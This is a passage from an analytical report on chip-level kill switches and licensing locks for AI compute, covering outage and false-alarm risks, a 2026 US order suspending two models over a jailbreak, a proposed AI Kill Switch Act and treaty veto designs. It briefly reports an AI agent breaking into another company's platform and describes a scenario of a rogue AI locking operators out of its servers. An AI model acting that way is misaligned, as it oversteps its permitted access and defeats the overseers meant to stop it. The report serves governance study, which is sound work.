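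Google had a similar failure with its older Chromecasts, small devices that play video on a television. They relied on a certificate that was valid from March 12, 2015, to March 9, 2025, according to Cyber Security News (2025). When it expired, the devices stopped working. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) reports that the repair reached only devices that were still online, and that Google warned owners not to reset theirs because this could make recovery harder.

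Staff at an AI datacenter could make the same mistake. If licenses stopped arriving, a technician might try turning the chips off and on again. With Petrie's design, this would erase the remaining allowance and stop chips that could have run for days.

### If the keys are gone

A lapsed license does no lasting harm if the authority can issue another. But if every copy of the signing key were lost, the chips would stay off for good. A fire or a badly planned equipment replacement could destroy the copies, as could an attacker.

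Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places. The Korean government had not done this for most of its systems. Only 28 of the 647 had a standby server, and none of the 96 that burned did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

Each backup is also something to steal. Suppose that over the life of the chips, each copy of the key has a 1% chance of being lost and a 1% chance of being stolen. With three full copies, the chance of losing them all is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3%:

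1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.03

Splitting the key works better. If any three of five pieces can rebuild it, the chance of losing it and the chance of theft are each about 1 in 100,000, provided the pieces are in separate places and no single fire, flood or administrator can affect three of them. If different batches of chips also had separate keys, losing one key would disable only one batch.

### Seventy-eight minutes

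CrowdStrike makes security software that watches business computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released a faulty update that crashed computers running Windows. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then it had reached 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were in organizations that run important services.

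*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans to identify disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 disrupted services identified, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. The internet scans could not show whether staff had found other ways to do the work or whether any patient was harmed.

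Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed, so someone had to work on each one directly. About 99% of the affected software was back online by July 29, ten days later, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such updates, but a bug in it let the faulty one through. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that staff also trusted the update because earlier ones of the same type had worked. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out updates of this type without those precautions because these updates were meant to respond quickly to new threats.

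CrowdStrike's main remedy was to release these updates in stages too, starting with a small group of machines. If a licensing authority tried each update on 1% of chips first, a fault like this one would stop 1,000 chips out of 100,000. Staging would also delay urgent security fixes for the other 99%. It would not catch a fault like the one in the Chromecast certificate, which caused no trouble for ten years and then affected every device at once.

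CrowdStrike also promised customers more control over when they install updates. That control is harder to offer when a lock is meant to restrain the chip's owner, because the owner could use it to refuse updates forever. Under the three-month update rule in the flexHEG papers, even an honest owner who distrusted a new version could not delay installing it for long.

Petrie's security blocks are less exposed to bad updates because their circuits are permanent. But Petrie acknowledges that a flaw in those circuits, which would also be permanent, could block legitimate use. Having many blocks makes accidental stops more likely. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of jamming each year, and one jammed block spoiled the chip's results, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have about a 1% chance of failing that year. Petrie expects chip designers to control this risk with the methods they already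 use for other circuits.

### A real order, given by mistake

Even if the licensing system worked correctly, officials could shut down a datacenter by mistake if they believed a false alarm. American missile warning systems produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reconstructs from declassified documents.

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack for a test had somehow got into the live warning display. The same false attack appeared on displays at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command center. Ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers canceled the alert because neither the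 warning satellites nor the radars showed an attack.

On June 3, 1980, a 46-cent chip failed in a NORAD computer that regularly sent out messages reporting 000 missiles launched. The fault changed some of the zeros to twos, so commanders read that 2 missiles were coming, and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept the system running to find the fault, and three days later it happened again. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo from that day, notes that some bomber crews started their engines again but the emergency command aircraft stayed where it was.

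In 1979 three command centers saw the same apparent attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because all three got their information from NORAD. The satellites and radars were useful because officers could check them separately. Similarly, if five key holders who must approve a shutdown all relied on one report, they could all be wrong even if each was honest and careful.

Someone could also exploit this deliberately. An attacker who can't forge a shutdown order could plant false evidence, such as records of an AI system trying to escape, and the key holders would then sign a genuine order.

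Independent evidence would help against both mistakes and forgeries. Suppose an authority watches 1,000 datacenters, and an automatic detector at each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. The authority would get about one false alarm per day. If it acted only when a second, independent detector with the same error rate also gave an alarm that day, it would act on a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. But it would also act more slowly, and would miss a real emergency that only one detector noticed.

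Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter to expect more false alerts, but said "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this was too optimistic, since officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Still, commanders could reverse the early steps, such as starting engines. An AI authority could likewise slow the chips first and shut them down only after confirming the evidence.

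### Three days of grace

The right length for a license depends on which accident worries the authority more. A three-day license can keep a chip running through a three-day outage, but it may also let the chip run for three more days after the authority withdraws its approval because the chip is running something dangerous.

The protection is slightly worse than this suggests, because an outage might begin just before the chip was due to renew its license. Suppose a full license lasts for time *V* and the chip renews it at intervals of *R*. The chip is certain to keep running only through an outage shorter than *V* − *R*. If the authority withdraws approval just after a renewal, the chip can still run for the full time *V*.

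| Full license lasts | Chip renews it | Outage it is sure to survive | Longest run after approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 3 days | Every day | 2 days | 3 days |
| 3 days | Every hour | 2 days 23 hours | 3 days |
| 14 days | Every day | 13 days | 14 days |

Renewing licenses every hour nearly closes the gap, but each block then needs 24 licenses a day instead of the two Petrie assumes. For a million chips, the authority would have to sign about 2.8 million licenses per second.

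The outages above suggest how long a license would have to last. O2's lasted about a day. Tully and colleagues found that most of the hospital services they timed recovered within 6 hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48 hours. A three-day license would have covered O2's outage and most of the hospital ones, but not the outage from the Daejeon fire.

A three-day delay would also let 100,000 chips, each running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, more than twice the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The delay matters less with smugglers, who need the chips for months.

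During an outage, an operator could make the allowance last longer by running only urgent work. An authority could also give short licenses to clusters that only train models, where a false stop does less harm, and longer ones to clusters that serve hospitals. It would then have to make sure nobody trained models on the chips with longer licenses.

### One fault, every chip

Accidents that affect chips one at a time hardly matter. Suppose the lock on each chip stops it by mistake once in a million years of operation. In a datacenter with 100,000 chips, the number of false stops per year would be:

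100,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.1

The datacenter would lose one chip every ten years, far fewer than it would lose to ordinary hardware faults. But one bad update could stop all 100,000 at once. If that happened once in 20 years, it would cause an average of 5,000 false stops per year, 50,000 times as many as individual faults would. A bad update would have to happen at most once in a million years for shared faults to cause no more stops than individual ones.

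No authority could show that from experience. Even after a million updates without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as three in a million. CrowdStrike had released only four updates of this type before the faulty one. A limit on accidental shutdowns should therefore apply to the whole fleet, as the late-1960s nuclear limit applied to the whole arsenal. A very low failure rate for each chip would be almost no evidence of how likely a mass shutdown is.

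Some defenses against attacks make accidental shutdowns more likely. For example, a chip with several kinds of security block runs only if every kind works. If there were five kinds, each with an independent 1% chance of a flaw that made it jam, the chance of at least one jamming would be about 5%. Two stronglinks make a nuclear weapon safer because either one can keep it off, but each added check that can keep an AI chip off is another way for an honest user to lose service.

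An authority could limit the damage by dividing the chips into groups with separate keys, servers and update schedules. With ten equal groups, a fault in one would stop 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. But the authority would have to pay for and secure ten systems. A hospital's service could move to the other nine groups if they had room, but a training run spread across all ten would stop if any one group stopped.

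## Who could order a shutdown under national law?

A lock on AI chips is useful to a government only if it has the legal power to operate the lock. The United States has no law written to let officials shut down an AI system. In June 2026 the government still stopped two of the most capable AI models by sending a letter to the company that ran them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed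 the department had sent the letter. The department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026).

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The controls ended on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and users got the models back on July 1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also confirmed the change (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

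The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts, but outsiders could not tell which was right. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said it could help produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It also said the letter contained no details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

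The shutdown needed no special hardware. Anthropic cut off its users within hours, using its own systems, because it was an American company that chose to comply. The same letter would have had no effect on a smuggler. The letter also led Anthropic to cut off far more users than its wording required, because the company had no way to exclude only foreigners.

Cutting off users also does not necessarily stop a model from running. As Anthropic described the order, American employees could lawfully have kept running both models inside the company. If the danger had been a runaway AI rather than a hostile user, the order would not have addressed it.

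### When is a chatbot's answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license to export a particular item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the requirement covered any transfer of the two models to a foreign person anywhere. Such letters take effect immediately, and the department has often used them to block sales of chip technology to China. But none had been this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

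The letter was also a sudden change of policy. Ten days earlier the White House had chosen voluntary reviews of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible. A later Harvard Law Review essay, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is more skeptical. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreigners. It is also unclear whether a foreigner who types a question and reads the answer has received an export. The user never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In 2016 it wrote that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

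Commerce could reply that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version a computer runs, which is possible but laborious. Giving a foreigner in the United States the running version does not count as an export, so the possibility of distillation should not make access an export either. The comparison is reasonable, but distillation is a practical threat, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing it.

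In January the House had passed a bill extending export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

Even if Commerce was right, export law only fits cases where the wrong people might get a technology. An AI system could escape its operators' control in an American datacenter without anyone exporting anything.

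### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to create a shutdown power specifically for AI. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors also mentioned the June order, for which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

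The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company if both of these are true:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous calendar year.

The company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access to it, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would decide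 which companies, models and incidents the law covers.

Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown once it determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

1. Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
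3. The system hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system escaped control, meaning that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Companies would have to report such incidents within 15 days of learning of them. After a shutdown order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary. This would meet the sixth test, confirmation by the threatened party, much more easily than a treaty could, because the inspectors would be working in their own country with legal authority.

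The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department didn't answer, the request would fail. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company shut down by mistake might wait a week for its first ruling. The company would also have 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it.

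Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would be severe for a company that barely qualified. But it adds up to $7.3 billion a year, and a company whose system brought in more revenue than that could pay the fine and keep the system running. The attorney general could also take the company to court.

The bill sets no requirements for chips or chipmakers. A developer could comply with ordinary software, as Anthropic did in June. The bill also mentions limiting the computing power given to a system, but datacenter operators can already do that without changing a chip.

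As written, the bill might not have applied to either incident its sponsors cite. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had earned nothing in 2025 and would have failed the revenue test. As far as is publicly known, the jailbreak also had not caused any of the four kinds of incident. OpenAI had not yet released the model involved in the Hugging Face breach, and the breach began during a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. The test exception arguably stopped applying once the agent had broken into another company, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Even then, the model would still have had to meet the revenue test.

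Homeland Security could fix the revenue problem in its rules, perhaps by treating successive models as one product. Otherwise the law would tend not to cover the newest models, whose behavior people understand least.

It also offers little protection against models whose weights anyone can download, since a developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. When Lieu called for quick passage in August, he cited hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

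At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that Britain's government, by contrast, rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September.

### Who decides, on what evidence, and over what?

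Klaassen and Frazier (2026) wrote in an October article on the legal site Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, that the kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified.

Lieu's bill is fairly clear that the secretary of homeland security would decide. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto an order. One official can act faster than a quorum but can also abuse the power more easily. The safeguards mostly come after the order, in the appeal and a required report to Congress. They might discourage a secretary from punishing a company for political reasons, but the company could lose a week of business before anyone overruled him.

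The bill sets no standard of proof and doesn't require Homeland Security to show the company its evidence. Anthropic's main complaint in June was about the same issue. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for that power days before the letter arrived.

Requiring an incident first gives companies some protection against orders based on speculation, but it also delays action. The government would not always have to wait for deaths or damage, since an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor would be enough. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacks both a trusted process for judging these risks and remedies proportionate to them. The bill's milder measures would help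 with the remedies but would not help officials judge a disputed jailbreak.

The bill also has no procedure for proving that an order is genuine. A nuclear crew receives an authentication code with its orders, but a company would have to verify a shutdown order itself. Homeland Security could easily fix this in its rules, for example by signing its orders digitally.

What to shut off depends on the incident. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a shutdown could target anything from one network address or chip to a whole datacenter, and that the AI's developer may not control the right switch. Before giving an order, officials would need to know where the incident was coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, and whom to call. If an AI agent had escaped onto rented servers, they might need several cloud and network companies to act together. Lieu's bill,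 however, is mainly about the company that offers the AI system.

The Washington Examiner's opinion piece against the bill, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opens with a scenario it treats as science fiction, in which a rogue AI changes the passwords on its servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. If that happened, a shutdown program on the same servers would be useless, and somebody would have to cut the power or the network. Homeland Security could guard against this by requiring that the switch not depend on the AI system.

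### Finding a chip without stopping it

The Chip Security Act does deal with hardware. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in 2025 to stop advanced American chips from reaching China illegally. An August 2025 House version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require that covered chips have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export.

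Supporters say a location check is not a kill switch, because it shows the seller or the government where a chip is without shutting it down. The CAIS Action Fund says the checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. It also argues that they would allow more exports, because without them Commerce has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and approving more sales, which makes smuggling easier.

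The location requirement supports their argument. It does not require a chip to stop working if it fails a check, and it covers only technology that is feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so Petrie's security blocks, which nobody has built, would not qualify. But a later law could change what happens after a failed check by requiring region locking, which disables chips whose location the system can't verify. The location checks would already be in place.

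The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would make chips less secure. The size of the added risk depends on the design. A program that only reads data and answers timing messages gives intruders little to exploit, while a program with deep access to the firmware could let them take over the chip.

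The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, Senate negotiators planned to add the bill to the annual defense policy bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Sen. Banks's office, though the defense bill's own future was still uncertain.

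### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

Nvidia has made the best-known case against building a kill switch into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that such a switch would be a permanent flaw outside the user's control and a single point of failure for hackers to attack. His main example was the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 for encrypting telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key, divided between two agencies, so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The project failed within a few years.

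The comparison with Clipper is only partial. Someone who stole the Clipper keys could have listened to private calls, while someone who stole the key that signs operating licenses could run chips without permission but couldn't read their owners' data. Clipper's best-known technical flaw, which the computer scientist Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users keep the encryption while preventing the government from listening. Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners will find a way around a built-in control than that outsiders will seize it.

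Reber's argument about a single point of failure is stronger when applied to the licensing authority, because an attack on that authority could idle every chip that needs its approval. His point about permanence also holds for any lock built into a chip's circuits.

Reber distinguished a hardware switch from tools like "find my phone", which the user controls and can choose not to use. Nvidia's tracking software was also optional and controlled by the user until the company made it compulsory for some overseas customers.

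China had raised the same concern a few days before Reber wrote. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

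China presented no public evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's denial could not prove that there wasn't one. To settle the matter, Nvidia would have had to let Chinese experts examine its designs and compare them with finished chips. That would have exposed its most valuable secrets to a country trying to build competing chips. Congress had only proposed location checks at the time, so a bill that did not require a kill switch was enough to make a foreign government suspect one.

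## Could rival states hold a switch over each other's datacenters?

In 2025 China objected to the possibility that Americans could track or disable its Nvidia chips. Some proposals for an AI treaty go much further. They would ask China and the United States each to run its largest clusters only with the other's continuing approval, or to give the other a way to stop them.

No public record shows rival states giving each other this kind of veto over their nuclear weapons. The United States did offer its nuclear weapon locks to a rival and share keys with an ally.

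### Sharing the lock and sharing the key

American officials offered the Soviet Union information about PALs in 1971. The two countries were enemies, but each was safer if no rogue officer on the other side could fire a weapon. The offer also required little trust. Soviet engineers would have built the locks and Soviet leaders would have chosen the codes, so the United States would have gained no power to stop a Soviet launch. The Soviets were not interested. The United States has also offered PAL designs to other nuclear powers.

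Governments could do the same with AI. One country could publish a good design for an emergency stop, and its rival could build it and keep the keys. That would help the rival stop a runaway AI system, but it wouldn't help enforce a treaty if the rival wanted to keep its system running.

Britain and the United States went further with Thor, an American missile stationed in England from the late 1950s. The defence secretary, Michael Heseltine, later told Parliament in a written answer that Britain had owned and operated Thor "under a dual-key arrangement with the United States" (Hansard, 1983). Each government controlled one of two keys, and nobody could use the weapon without both. The similar Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey came under NATO's commander in Europe instead, according to Twigg and Scott (2000).

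A veto can also rest on a promise. Asked about American cruise missiles due to arrive in Britain, Heseltine said the United States would own and operate them under joint-control arrangements agreed by the two governments. He mentioned no British key. President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Macmillan had already settled in 1958 how their governments would consult before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces with American warheads. Later leaders repeatedly updated and reaffirmed that agreement, according to *A matter of joint decision*.

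The dual key shows that two governments can each hold a working veto over the same weapon. But Britain and the United States had the same main enemy, and neither would have gained by leaving the other defenseless, whereas a rival might gain a great deal from disabling the other's defenses. The closest Washington and Moscow came to a shared veto was the 1971 accidents agreement, in which each side promised only to do its best to destroy its own stray missiles.

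### Proposals for shared control

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research problems, describes an early version of the idea for AI. Two imaginary organizations, the Alpha Institute and the Beta Institute, give each other some control over their use of AI. In the simplest case, a computer runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Since cryptography alone might not be secure enough, the partners could also divide the system physically and each keep a part. The owner of a nuclear weapon does something similar by removing a critical component and storing it elsewhere.

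The "start switch" that Sastry and colleagues proposed would apply to one training run at a time. Governments would need some information about a run before voting on it, but its developer would want to reveal little to a rival. Sastry and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs might help. These are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true which reveal nothing else, so a developer might prove that a run was below an agreed size without showing anyone the code. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out who would choose the signatories, or what would happen when one failed to respond.

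The third flexHEG paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), has the most detailed treaty proposals. It considers how states might keep any one of them from getting too far ahead in AI. One option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing through some kind of operating license. A narrower veto would cover only new types of frontier training run or much larger deployments of existing models. Aarne and Petrie do not expect states to use the veto regularly. They see it as leverage for a country that is falling behind to press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

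Under one proposal, several governments could jointly control the rules inside each chip's guarantee processor. All the approving governments, probably a few major powers or blocs, would have to sign any change. The chips lock if their rules expire without an update, so a disagreement could stop every chip in the system. To prevent this, a smaller group of approvers, such as a majority, could extend the current rules.

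The extension creates a loophole if too few governments have to sign it. Suppose all the approvers adopt a stricter rule after learning of a new danger. If one signature is enough to extend the old rules, a government could secretly extend them for its own datacenters while everyone else obeyed the new rule. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the risk of a hostage crisis. With three approvers and majority voting, any two could refuse an extension until the third gave them what they wanted. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor that would not sign two conflicting versions, though they leave the details to further research.

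*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, the "pause button" report, would give the switch to a central body instead. An international organization or a group of trusted governments would set a limit on training, perhaps 10<sup>25</sup> operations at first, and would stop renewing chips' licenses when it wanted a pause. An expert panel would revise the limit as developers learned to do more with less computing. The report takes the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate as models, and includes the inspectorate's practice of surprise inspections at a member's request. But rivalry would still be a problem, because the body's members would have to agree on who controls its keys.

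### A hostile government and an absent one

The voting rule determines how much harm a government could do by refusing to cooperate, and how much it could do by accident:

| Rule | What one hostile government could do | What happens if one government is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can order a stop | Stop the machines, unless their owner blocks the order | The machines keep running |
| All must sign each license | Stop the machines by not signing | The machines stop when their licenses expire |
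| A majority must sign | Nothing without partners | The machines keep running if a majority remains |
| Any one can sign | Keep a dangerous machine running | The machines keep running if anyone else will sign |

"Any party can stop" and "all must approve" both give every government a veto, but under the second rule a government's silence is enough to shut datacenters down. A stop order is a deliberate act, and its signature shows who sent it. When approval is required from all, a government could idle a rival's datacenters by doing nothing and then blame a computer fault. A coup or an earthquake in one member state could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

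Negotiators could decide that a request left unanswered for a week counts as approved. An attacker might then get approval for a dangerous training run by cutting off communications with the government that would have objected.

Majority voting avoids most of these problems, but Aarne and Petrie think major states would insist on a veto because the others could otherwise outvote one of them, for example to pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in that country. Majority voting also doesn't help two rivals on their own, since a majority of two is both of them. The United States and China would have to bring in other governments and agree on which ones.

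### Would a state accept a rival's veto?

American commanders would not put destruct devices on their own armed missiles, partly because an enemy might steal the codes. Under a mutual veto over datacenters, each state's rival would hold the disablement codes from the start. The danger would also grow as governments relied more on AI. Aarne and Petrie remark that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those AI systems will in practice control the country.

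Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, not technical, because many states would refuse to give anyone so much leverage. Sastry and colleagues warn that cutting countries off from chips gives them a reason to build a separate supply chain. A foreign veto over their datacenters could have the same effect, and chips from that supply chain would have no switch.

One compromise would limit the veto to chips used for AI research and exempt those that serve the public. Governments would then have to make sure nobody did research on the exempt chips.

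Each side would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could design the sealed enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They would not have a bloc design its rival's guarantee processor, because that bloc could hide a flaw in the license check and use it to restrict the rival's chips.

To see whether two rivals would keep an agreement once they had made it, Aarne and Petrie use a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning an unrestricted AI race is worth *W*, while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides. If the race leads to catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the first side to break the agreement wins with probability *q*, then breaking it is worth:

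*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*

The agreement is stable if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie take *W* as 1.5 and *p* as 10%, which gives:

1.5 × 0.9 × *q* < 1, so *q* < 0.74

A government would therefore need to be about 74% sure of winning before it gained by cheating. If the other side would notice quickly and respond, *q* should stay much closer to 50%.

The 74% threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance of winning would be enough to make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie also admit that no state would consider defeat by a rival as bad as a catastrophe such as nuclear war. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of zero, the threshold would fall from 74% to 68%. However, they also make a small mistake that understates their case. They say cheating is never worthwhile once the risk reaches 1/*W*, or 67%, but their formula gives 1 − 1/*W*, or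 33%.

In the same model, a country with a large lead might never join an agreement. If it had an 80% chance of winning the race, it would gain from joining only if it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than about 17%, or if the other side offered concessions.

A switch could make cheating more attractive. A government that secretly found a way around the license check could stop signing its rival's licenses and keep its own chips running. If that raised its chance of winning to 90%, cheating would be worth about 1.2, more than it gets from the agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could make binding rules on chips unacceptable to many important states.

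They conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if states only verified each other's behavior and left the chips able to run anything. A government that caught its rival cheating could then respond immediately with its own machines. Their conclusion is strong evidence against a mutual switch because they helped design the hardware. But if an agreement based only on verification broke down, both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race.

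### Would it pay to go first in a crisis?

A nuclear first strike is tempting if it could destroy the weapons the other side would use to retaliate. Refusing to sign chip licenses would leave the other side able to retaliate. If Beijing stopped approving licenses for American chips, Washington could still stop approving them for Chinese chips an hour later, even if every American cluster was already idle.

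The side that went first would gain a little time, at most a day if licenses last three days and chips renew them daily. A government that refused to approve its rival's renewals just after its own chips had renewed could run those chips for three more days, while its rival's would stop after two or three.

This balance depends on both sides having about as much to lose. A country that was behind in AI, with fewer licensed chips, might be glad to see everything stop. The balance also depends on neither side having a way around the lock, and a government in a crisis could not be sure that its rival had none. It might start removing the locks from its own chips as a precaution, which would confirm its rival's suspicion that it was trying to escape the switch.

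Stop orders would be more dangerous because they take effect at once. The first state to send one could disable AI systems that its rival's military was using. A government that feared this would disconnect its clusters as soon as a crisis began. The switch would then be useless when it mattered most, and the rival might see the disconnection as preparation for war.

### Confirming that the machines are off

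A threatened country has to be able to see that a shutdown is real, as Frankel argued about missiles. This should be easier with a datacenter, which stays in one place. But an operator can turn a datacenter back on, so someone has to keep watching it for as long as the agreement lasts.

A sharp fall in power use is good evidence that a datacenter has shut down. Hidden generators could keep the chips running without registering on the grid's meters, but an infrared camera would still show that they were running, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat.

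The remaining power use has to be very low, though. If the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s kept 5% of its 130 megawatts on, supposedly for lights and storage, that would be 6.5 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, it could run:

6,500 ÷ 1.3 = 5,000 chips

Five thousand chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, would reach the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 23 days. Inspectors would have to go inside the datacenter, or at least measure the AI servers' power separately.

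A running datacenter's power use reveals little about what it is computing. Ansari points out that climate simulations and financial modeling can look like AI training, and that nobody has published an error rate for detecting training this way. Researchers have done better with software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity. It recognized training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to disguise the work. Checking that a cluster was completely off would therefore be much easier than checking that it had stopped training and was only serving customers.

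Governments may also keep inspectors out for fear of spies. Nuclear experts faced the same problem with warheads and developed "information barriers", which reveal only enough about a warhead to show that it complies with an agreement. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could likewise report a single bit, "complied" or "did not comply". Both governments would still have to trust the device that sent it.

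A government could hide some of its chips by claiming to have lost them. The claim would be hard to disprove, because some chips do go missing. Aarne and Petrie suggest verifiably denying licenses to chips reported lost, which would not harm an honest owner.

### Sabotage without consent

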